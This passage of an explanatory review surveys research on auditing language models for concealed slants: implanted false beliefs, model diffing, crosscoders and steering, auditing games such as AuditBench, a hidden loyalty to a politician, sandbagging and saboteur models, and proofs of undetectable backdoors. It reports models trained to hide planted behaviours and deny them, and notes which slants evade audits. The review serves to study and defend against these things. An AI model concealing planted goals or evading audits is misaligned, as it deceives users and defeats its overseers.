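Other tests challenged the implanted beliefs directly. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The beliefs mostly survived, and the model often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Longer reasoning did not consistently help the model reject them either. In one case, Qwen3-32B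 noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Probe trained to spot implanted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
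| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Caught them |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Caught them |

Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge did not hold up consistently. The model used the inverse cube law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Claims were easier to implant the more probable they were to the original model. "The miners fired first" is a plausible statement about a little-known event, so it should be easy to implant.

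The probe results should worry an auditor most. Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false. They did the same for claims that the researchers had only put in a system prompt, even though the model often abandoned those claims under pressure. A probe's classification is therefore poor evidence that a claim is true or that the model sincerely believes it.

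The stricter probe in the table worked better because Slocum and colleagues trained it on other implanted claims, with the false ones labeled. An auditor of a commercial model has no such labels. Slocum and colleagues also caution that a claim that looks different internally may not be one the model disbelieves. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

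### Belief or performance?

The model might, however, only be acting as if it believed the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish believing from role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that checking whether a model has adopted an implanted belief is no easier than checking whether it holds an ordinary one. This matters for auditing because a model that is role-playing may still hold a more accurate account that an auditor could elicit.

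Slocum and colleagues compared their trained models with one they had told to pretend to believe a false claim. The pretending model gave the false answer to ordinary questions but often dropped it when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while the trained models mostly kept it. This makes it unlikely that the trained models were simply pretending, though it can't rule out a more persistent pretence.

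Implanted beliefs can still be shallow in other ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early experiments, such beliefs appeared reliably under direct questions but often had no effect on later tasks. The same pattern appeared on political subjects in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, where synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behavior on other tasks. Training on liberal and conservative conversations, however, did affect other tasks.

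These findings partly conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used implanted claims widely. One possible reason is that they implanted isolated facts, and they note that values and connected systems of belief may behave differently. The conflict suggests that an auditor could ask a chatbot directly who was to blame, then ask it to draft a memorial inscription. If it blames the miners in its direct answer but leaves the question open in the inscription, the belief may be shallow. If it blames them in both, the chatbot may be either the implanted model or the uninformed one.

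### Models that stop at a date

An uninformed model was never trained on the evidence. Researchers have built extreme examples by training models only on text from before a chosen year. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, the largest such model they knew of. The Decoder reports that the model's output expresses doubt that there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

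Such models can make some use of evidence that was not in their training data. When Levine and colleagues showed talkie examples of programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, it wrote a few correct programs of its own, all very simple. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on pre-1900 text and then trained further to reason about experiments that pre-1900 physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on a physics test, but because it needed special training, its result is only weak evidence that an uninformed chatbot would revise its account of Tarn Hill after reading the coroner's notes.

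An auditor can also look for a gap by measuring a model's surprise at a text, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of one in 2 to the power of 120, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Talkie's average surprise at short descriptions of historical events rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found similar rises around the cut-off dates of several period models, but not in an ordinary modern model.

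*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to removing a source. It tests a classical Chinese model trained on books from before 1840. Measured against a modern model, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Liu then trained two smaller models, one with later court records and one without. The ratio was 1.16 with the records and 1.33 without them, and the two models diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin. An auditor can therefore measure the effect of a large block of missing text if they have a comparable model trained with that text.

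The trace would be much less clear for a single event. A model might assign a low probability to the soldiers' letters because someone removed them from its training data, because it has learned the opposite account, or because few people ever wrote about them. Asking the model to recall the event is not much more informative. TypewriterLM, the 1913 model that Luo and colleagues built, correctly dated and explained at most 6.2% of events from before its cut-off and 0.1% of later ones. It was therefore only about 1.07 times as likely to fail on a later event as on an earlier one. For talkie, which recalled 34.5% of earlier events, the ratio is about 1.5.

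The builders tried hard to keep later facts out of their models, but some got in, which is more encouraging for auditors. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one contains information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM learned of the 1964 Civil Rights Act because the library catalogue listed some journals under the year they began. Someone who removed the coroner's notes from a modern corpus might also miss a footnote or a newspaper letter, though searching for one town's name is easier than dating millions of books.

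Removing an event might also leave inconsistencies. It would be suspicious if a chatbot could report that historians began to argue about Tarn Hill when an archive opened, but not what the archive contained. The period models can't test this directly, because a cut-off date removes both an event and every later reference to it.

Leaks can also go unnoticed. Liu checked the Lüshi-1840 corpus and still found later material in it, but no test of the finished model revealed it. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their model. An auditor can check for a named, dated event, but to find a value, the auditor has to elicit particular answers and judge them.

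## What does comparing two models reveal?

Most audits test for a slant the auditor already suspects, for example on a censored topic, a missing document or a political party. An auditor who has never heard of Tarn Hill will not ask who fired first there. Model diffing compares two models, usually the suspect one and an earlier version or a rival, and looks for any differences, so in principle the auditor needs no list of suspected biases.

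### The same questions to a model and its base

The simplest comparison uses a fixed list of questions. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models that other groups had made by fine-tuning it. Saiga is adapted for Russian. Lapa is adapted for Ukrainian, as is MamayLM, which comes from a Bulgarian institute. Because all three were built from Gemma, the researchers treat differences from it as effects of the fine-tuning.

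The researchers chose ten disputes about Ukraine, such as whether the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 were a coup organised by the United States. Each prompt paired the internationally recognised account with the Russian government's, and the model had to divide 100% between them. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, once as an analytical task and once as a casual question, which gave 240 results. Five repeats of each prompt produced identical percentages.

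One might expect the Russian model to favour the Russian account. On the analytical prompts in Russian, it did the opposite:

| Model | Average probability given to the recognised account | Difference from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | – |
| Saiga (Russian) | 78% | +8 points |
| MamayLM (Ukrainian) | 77.5% | +7.5 points |
| Lapa (Ukrainian) | 50.5% | −19.5 points |

The two models differed most on the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi" regime. Saiga gave the recognised account 95% and Lapa gave it 30%, although both listed much the same evidence, including the poor election results of far-right parties. Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate historical arguments.

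The differences between models varied with the language and format of the prompts. On analytical prompts, the average gap between Saiga and Lapa was 15 points in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian. MamayLM scored 7.5 points above Gemma on the analytical prompts in Russian but 6.5 points below it on the casual ones. Two auditors using different formats would have disagreed about which way fine-tuning had moved the model.

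Subtracting the base model's score also doesn't show what caused the difference. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text included more rebuttals of propaganda and that Lapa's included little political argument, but this is a guess about the data. Fine-tuning could also have produced an average near 50% by making Lapa worse at weighing evidence in Russian. Gemma is a less neutral baseline than the study assumes. In one Russian answer, it wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, then gave that position 35%.

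### Comparing answers to ordinary requests

An auditor can also work without the list of questions by sending both models ordinary requests and having a third model look for patterns. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a language model described how the two answers differed. Software grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "one model uses more tables". A grader model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

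This method detected an undocumented change between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stable version used tables in 0.7% of answers, and the preview used them in 13.9%. The method also detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice more often, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of test prompts.

It failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because none of the model's answers stated the assumption. A slant about a single event would be just as easy to miss, because few ordinary prompts would concern that event.

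Kempf and colleagues also ran the answers through another model equipped with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that model's internal activity into recognisable features, and looked for features that one model's answers triggered more often. This more technical method was about as accurate as the simpler one, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. For example, it found that the Gemini preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder found more pipe and hyphen characters. The comparison covered only methods that work from the models' answers, so it doesn't show that simple methods can match those that use the models' word scores or internal activity.

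### Comparing word scores

A model's answer contains only the tokens it selected, but at every step the model scores each token in its vocabulary. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares these scores before and after fine-tuning. The method runs both models on ordinary web text and, at each position, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on, and the top tokens serve as a fingerprint of the fine-tuning. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, giving 30,000 lists. If training on articles about Tarn Hill made the word "miners" slightly more likely everywhere, that word could top the ranking even if neither model ever wrote it.

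The researchers tried this on a model from an auditing game, which its builders had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and then to conceal them. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. The choice of text also affected which words appeared. One belief was about colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

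Matching words to beliefs is easier for someone who already has the list of beliefs. The top tokens also included "Tech" and "math", and an auditor without the list could hardly have guessed the model's beliefs about either. A word also shows the subject of a slant but not its direction. "Miners" and "soldiers" might both top the ranking whether the model was trained to blame the miners or the soldiers. Kocher and colleagues call their evaluation limited. The method also requires both models' scores and a shared set of tokens, so it mostly suits versions of the same model.

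The models in such tests may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in a model's internal activity, even when the model processes random text. A developer could weaken these signs by mixing other material into the training data. When Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, Diff Mining still worked better than the earlier method, which averages differences in internal activity.

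### One dictionary for two models

Two models from different companies organise their internal activity differently, so an auditor can't simply subtract one from the other. A crosscoder gets around this by learning a common dictionary for both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

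1. Both models read the same text, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. At each matching point, the researchers record the activity in a middle layer of each model, which is a list of thousands of numbers. They collected 100 million pairs of lists.
2. The crosscoder learns a dictionary of 131,072 features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to accompany something in the text, such as legal language. A shared feature has one pattern for Qwen and another for Llama.
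3. The crosscoder tries to rebuild each pair of lists by adding together about 200 features. Training adjusts the patterns to reduce the error.
4. The researchers reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model. Features in Qwen's section can help to rebuild only Qwen's activity, and those in Llama's section only Llama's.
5. A language model reads the passages in which each feature was most active and describes what they have in common.

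Suppose both models have patterns for "protest" and "China", and Qwen also has one for politically sensitive protests. The shared features would reconstruct Llama's activity well but Qwen's with some error. Training could reduce that error by using one of Qwen's reserved features.

An ordinary crosscoder has no reserved sections, so training favours features that help to rebuild both models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the result to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An ordinary crosscoder did find a feature for Chinese government narratives in Qwen, but 1,897 other features ranked as more specific to one model.

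### The two national features

One of Qwen's reserved features was most active in text about dissent, persecution and human rights in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. One of Llama's reserved features, which they call "American exceptionalism", was most active in claims about how the United States compares with other countries.

A feature's description does not show whether the feature affects a model's answers, so the researchers tested this by adding or subtracting the feature's pattern while the model wrote, a method called steering. Qwen normally refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square. Subtracting the Chinese feature made it answer more truthfully, and adding the feature made it write propaganda. Adding the American feature to Llama turned a balanced description of the United States into a claim of American superiority. A grader model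 confirmed both effects on 30 prompts each. Translating either feature into the other model and adding it there had almost no effect.

The evidence of an existing slant is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Subtracting the Chinese feature removed censorship that Qwen shows in normal use, but subtracting the American feature had no clear effect on Llama, whose normal answer was already balanced. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can push Llama towards American exceptionalism, but not that Llama leans that way by itself.

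The Chinese feature appeared in all five training runs with reserved sections, and the American one in four. Narrower features about Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two runs each. The researchers also found a Chinese feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but the model's name indicates that it was built on Qwen, so this is not an independent confirmation.

### Thousands of false leads

Each model's reserved section held 6,553 features, of which 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and had reliable descriptions. That was too many to check by hand, so a Claude model flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important. Most were about subjects such as violence, hacking and sex. Similar features often appeared in both reserved sections, although a concept that both models have should be in the shared section.

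Of the 602 flagged features, Jiralerspong and Bricken present five ideological ones with clear steering effects, four in Qwen and one in Llama. All five got the top score on a separate test of whether a feature is specific to one model, but so did a feature for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen.

The researchers accept many false leads to miss fewer real differences. But the flagging step brings back the list of suspicions that model diffing was meant to avoid, because the instructions told Claude to look for harms such as censorship, prejudice and deception. A feature described as "labour disputes in the 1920s" would probably not have been flagged. Earlier work had also led the researchers to expect ideological features, but they were surprised to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

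Crosscoders also tend to miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, because rare patterns contribute little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for failing to rebuild the difference between the two models' activity. It found relevant features in ten test models. In one trained on a false claim about abortion, a feature was most active on words such as "Kansas", "margin" and "turnout". The method may therefore help find implanted beliefs, which elicitation can't expose. But it only matched the simpler method of averaging activity differences, which Diff Mining outperformed in its own tests.

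### Why a difference can't show who is right

Suppose an auditor asks two models how likely it is that the miners fired first. Let *t* be the probability the evidence supports, and let *a* and *b* be the models' errors. The models answer *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*, so their answers differ by *a* − *b*. Because *t* cancels out, the auditor can calculate this difference without knowing *t*, but can't tell from it which model is closer to *t*.

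If one model answers 90% and the other 60%, the difference is 30 points. At Tarn Hill, where the evidence might support 40%, both models are too confident that the miners fired first, especially the first model. At Eskmoor, where the evidence might support 95%, the first model is nearly right and the second is far too doubtful. If the same textbook had raised both models' answers by 20 points, the difference would still be 30.

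The Ukrainian results show the same limit. Saiga's eight-point gain over Gemma counts as resistance to disinformation only because Kamińska and Klynina specified which account was correct. An auditor who started from the Russian government's account would calculate the same eight points but call them a bias against Russia. On the annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the recognised account exactly 75% in Russian, so comparing them doesn't show whether 75% was too high or too low.

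Adding a third model and siding with the majority doesn't solve the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this happens more often among accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. Even a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

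### Choosing the comparison model

The choice of comparison model determines which slants an auditor can find:

| Comparison model | What the difference can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before the suspect training | The effects of that training | Any slant that was already there |
| A copy retrained to remove a suspected slant | The suspected slant, mixed with the retrainers' own choices | Anything the retraining left unchanged |
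| Another developer's model | Slants that the two do not share, among many unrelated differences | Slants common to both |

If the developer of the uninformed chatbot had removed the coroner's notes before pre-training, an earlier version would not help the auditor, because it would not have been trained on the notes either. The auditor would need a model from a developer who had kept them in the training data.

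When the original version is unavailable or has the same slant, a retrained copy may be the closest match. DeepSeek-R1 has public weights, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups fine-tuned it on factual answers to questions it had avoided. The new versions refused fewer political questions and kept their reasoning ability. But the people who wrote the new answers may have had a slant of their own, and comparing the new versions with the original would not separate their slant from DeepSeek-R1's.

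A model from another country is more likely to lack the suspect model's slant than one from the same country, though no single model can represent a country. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models described political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. It found differences between regions, but also among American models on progressive values, and between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at international users. An auditor should therefore use several comparison models from developers with different political interests. If the suspect model differs from all of them in the same way, the difference probably comes from the suspect model, although its answers may still be right.

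The auditor should also repeat the comparison in each relevant language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) ranked pairs of models on ideological scales in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten rankings reversed in Spanish or French, depending on the language and scale, though some reversals were between models with very similar positions.

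## Can auditors find a slant that was concealed on purpose?

A developer who slants a model deliberately may also train it to deny the slant. Researchers run auditing games to learn how often auditors would still find the slant. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team examines the model and tries to identify the behaviour without being told what it is. The organisers can score the result because they know what the first team planted.

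The games need no outside reference, but they can't show whether a planted claim is false. Suppose the first team trained a model to say that the miners fired first. The auditors would win by finding the planted claim, whether it was about Tarn Hill, where historians dispute it, or Eskmoor, where it is true.

### One game with four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the 52 false claims about AI graders that Kocher and colleagues later looked for with Diff Mining. The model learned to produce what the graders supposedly rated highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams then looked for this hidden goal. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

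One team is too few to show that access made the difference. The result also doesn't show which kind of access mattered most, because the successful teams searched both the training data and the model's internal activity. Auditors of a commercial model usually don't have access to either.

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because they then know the answer, but an AI agent with no memory of earlier audits can repeat the same game thousands of times.

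### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran such an agent on 56 models built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. There are four models for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and encouraging emotional attachment. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from synthetic documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model, some more thoroughly than others, not to admit its behaviour.

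The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched a description of that behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

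| What the agent had besides chat | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose first words the auditor supplies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
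| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked better than chat because a separate model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques worked no better than chat. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion with prompts written by the agent, the agent never used it.

Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 87% and 83% of audits of the two groups trained on documents. Since it averaged 58.0% overall, it must have averaged only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. The hardest group was trained on conversations and then trained more thoroughly not to admit its behaviour. Success on that group averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

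The agent sometimes had good evidence and still guessed wrong. One model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools.

### Russia and AI regulation

Two of the 14 behaviours are political. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The other is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific legislation.

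Sheshadri and colleagues give detailed results for one version of the model that is sceptical of regulation, which was trained on documents and received the weaker training against admitting its behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It succeeded in 15 with each of two batch tools, raw text and supplied first words.

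These tools helped the agent choose what to ask about. The sparse autoencoder listed features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the slant appeared. With chat alone, it had little reason to bring up AI policy.

The rates for this model are probably optimistic, because the researchers had developed and adjusted the tools using it and 11 other models. Two of the 12 were versions of the pro-Russian model.

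That model seems harder to expose. When announcing the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out the loyalty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened smaller AuditBench models for how clearly they showed their planted behaviour. The model sceptical of regulation passed, but the pro-Russian one did not. The slant may be hard to detect partly because it is faint, but even a faint slant could matter in a chatbot with millions of users.

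The grader in that screening also had a built-in reference. Its instructions gave the top score to conclusions that clearly favoured Russian positions, and zero to balanced answers with a neutral or Western-aligned conclusion. This works for finding a slant whose direction the researchers already know, but it would also give zero, the best possible score, to a model with a strong Western slant.

### Does the auditor need the weights?

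In AuditBench, the three best tools were all black-box, and the white-box tools did worse. This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, who argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. But these black-box tools involve removing the chat format, having the model write the user's messages or supplying the first words of an answer, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation, or a model with public weights, to use them.

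The white-box tools may also have done badly because they were early versions. In a later comparison on document-trained models, agents with *AuditBench*'s steering tool succeeded in 35–39% of audits, slightly less than an agent without it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better version, with which agents succeeded in 83–91%, about as often as with the best black-box tool. That test left out the models trained on conversations, which are harder to audit.

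Another white-box method makes the model describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of models. They then trained a single add-on to the weights that makes each of these models state its own behaviour. The add-on also worked on AuditBench models, which it had not seen in training. An agent equipped with it succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. (These audits probably took place before the AuditBench team corrected an error in its training data, so the 59% is not comparable with the 58.0% above.)

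Kane and colleagues instead measure how quickly a model learns a suspected behaviour. They train a small share of its parameters on examples of the behaviour, on the theory that a model with a hidden tendency will need less training to show it openly. They then divide the model's score after this partial training by its score after training all the adjustable parameters. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters trained, this ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for two behaviours the model had never shown, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

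The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model they were built on. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For example, to test the model that was sceptical of regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment of AI.

An auditor using this method needs to suspect the slant, but does not need to find the question that reveals it. The result is also hard to interpret. A model that quickly learns to blame striking miners may have a hidden slant, or it may have been trained on the Tarn Hill inquiry's report and no other account. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

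### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a slant that appears only in rare circumstances. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician, whom they do not name. The models were meant to encourage harmful action if a user held extreme views and wanted to help this politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants. In test conversations that met these conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the user supported a different politician, they did so at most once in 100 conversations.

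The researchers then audited the models with five static black-box techniques, meaning fixed sets of prompts written in advance. Some asked about the loyalty directly, and others supplied the start of a confession for the model to complete. The prompts reflected five levels of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Replies revealing the loyalty, all techniques | Best single technique |
|---|---|---|
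| Models can have hidden goals | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also when this loyalty appears | 0% | 0% |
| Also whom it favours, but not when it appears | 3–6% | 17% |
| Both whom and when | 5–17% | 33% |

Knowing the politician's name helped, but knowing only the circumstances did not. Even with full knowledge, the techniques revealed the loyalty much less often than the test conversations did, probably because most of the prompts were meant to elicit a confession, whereas the test conversations recreated the situation in which the loyalty appears. Once an auditor knows the subject of a slant, asking ordinary questions about that subject may work better than asking the model about itself.

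Petri, which holds whole conversations, couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones without information about both the politician and the circumstances. Even with that information, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of 20 conversations, compared with 40% for the trained model of the same size. Small models often go along with extreme requests, regardless of who benefits.

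Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by swapping the politician's name, as in a paired prompt. With full knowledge, the static techniques got loyal answers from the medium-sized model 18% of the time for the correct politician and 4–8% of the time for four others. An auditor could in principle try every politician in every circumstance, but testing 100 politicians in 20 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations.

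### Screening the training data

Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted | Planted conversations expected in 100 |
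|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | about 12 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | about 3 |

The screening probably missed about half of the planted conversations, but an auditor needs only one to start an investigation. The numbers are small, though, and reading the data works only if the auditor has access to it.

The planted conversations were also unusually easy to recognise, because they encouraged political violence. A textbook page stating that the miners of Tarn Hill fired first would look acceptable as training data, and so would the economics answers that Graham and colleagues used to shift a model's politics. To find a political slant in a corpus, an auditor would have to work out what the texts have in common and what is missing, which can't be done by rating each text in isolation.

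### How often would an innocent model fail?

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who accused every model of favouring Russia would catch all the models that did and wrongly accuse all the rest.

AuditBench does not provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent must submit ten guesses in each audit. If they are all different, at least nine are wrong even when the audit succeeds, and an auditor of a real model would not know which one to believe. Some tools produce convincing false leads. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions.

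Automatic graders also raise false alarms. In Lamerton and Roger's static audits, the grader flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, but when the researchers read them, they found that only 71 did.

To measure false alarms, organisers can include unmodified control models without telling the auditors which they are. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. And with only two controls, an auditor who wrongly flags half of all innocent models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, an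 auditor would have to clear 59 innocent models in a row.

The false-positive rate matters because deliberately slanted models may be rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 have a planted slant, and an audit catches 58% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others (the 5 and the 10% are invented). It would flag about three models with a planted slant and nine or ten without one, so more than three quarters of the flagged models would be false positives.

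A method with many false alarms can still be useful if the auditor knows how many to expect. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to two models that the organisers of an earlier game had trained to underperform deliberately on tests of ability. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the add-on, the two models described behaviour of this kind in 33.0% of their answers, while other AuditBench models did so in 15.8% of theirs. A single such answer is weak evidence, since it is only about twice as likely to come from a model trained to underperform as from one that was not. Over 100 answers, the difference between 33 and 16 would be hard to explain by chance.

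An unmodified model is an imperfect control for political slant, because most chatbots lean left on questionnaires even when nobody has planted a slant. An auditor who reported this lean in a control model would be correct, but the report would count as a false alarm in an auditing game.

### A proof that some planted behaviour is undetectable

Even with better tools, auditors can't detect every concealed slant. A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a secret signal. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

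They proved two main results, with different assumptions:

- For an auditor with black-box access, a backdoor can be undetectable in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge without a secret key. An auditor without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.
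- For an auditor who has the weights and the training data, a backdoor can still be undetectable in certain simple networks whose training relies on random numbers. This proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is too hard to solve efficiently.

The second result does not cover large language models as developers train them today. Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and a carelessly made one may be easy to find. But the results mean that passing an audit can't prove that a model has no planted behaviour.

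Undetectable backdoors are less of a threat to audits for ideological slant. The hidden behaviour appears only when someone sends the secret signal, and members of the public asking about a strike will not send it by accident. A slant meant to influence them has to appear in answers to questions they ask, and an auditor can ask the same questions. The developer could add the signal to selected users' conversations, but adding an instruction to the system prompt would be simpler.

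For most slants, the practical obstacle is the number of possible questions. If a slant affects one topic in 10,000 and an auditor tests 500 topics chosen at random, the auditor has about a 5% chance of testing the affected topic.

### From a planted habit to a slanted corpus

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank systematic political bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They worry more about models that scheme on someone's behalf, and note that bias is also harder to detect in a model that can scheme.

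Auditors can probably find a concealed slant if it is broad and affects familiar subjects. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through chat alone, because these behaviours appeared in ordinary answers. A model that favoured the Chinese Communist Party on every subject would be just as conspicuous. A slant limited to a few topics is harder to find, as the model sceptical of AI regulation shows. Even when a slant is easy to see, the auditor may not be able to tell whether anyone intended it.

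Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than a slant learned from a whole corpus. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models had narrow extra training, which leaves recognisable traces, and that behaviour which emerges more diffusely could be harder to audit. Shenoy and colleagues' results offer some support. In a test with two behaviours, models described a behaviour in 22–26% of answers when the researchers added it after training the add-on, but in only 8–10% when the model already had the behaviour before that training. A slant from pre-training would resemble the second case, because every later version of the model would have it.

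The success with document-trained models may not carry over either. Those models were trained on fictional reports describing a model with the planted behaviour, so when one continues a piece of raw text, it may reproduce part of a report and reveal the behaviour. A model trained on altered histories of Tarn Hill would instead reproduce an altered history, which would look like any other article about 1921 to an auditor who did not already know about the dispute.

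None of the 14 behaviours consists of missing knowledge, so AuditBench provides no evidence about the uninformed model, whose developer removed the coroner's notes without planting any behaviour.

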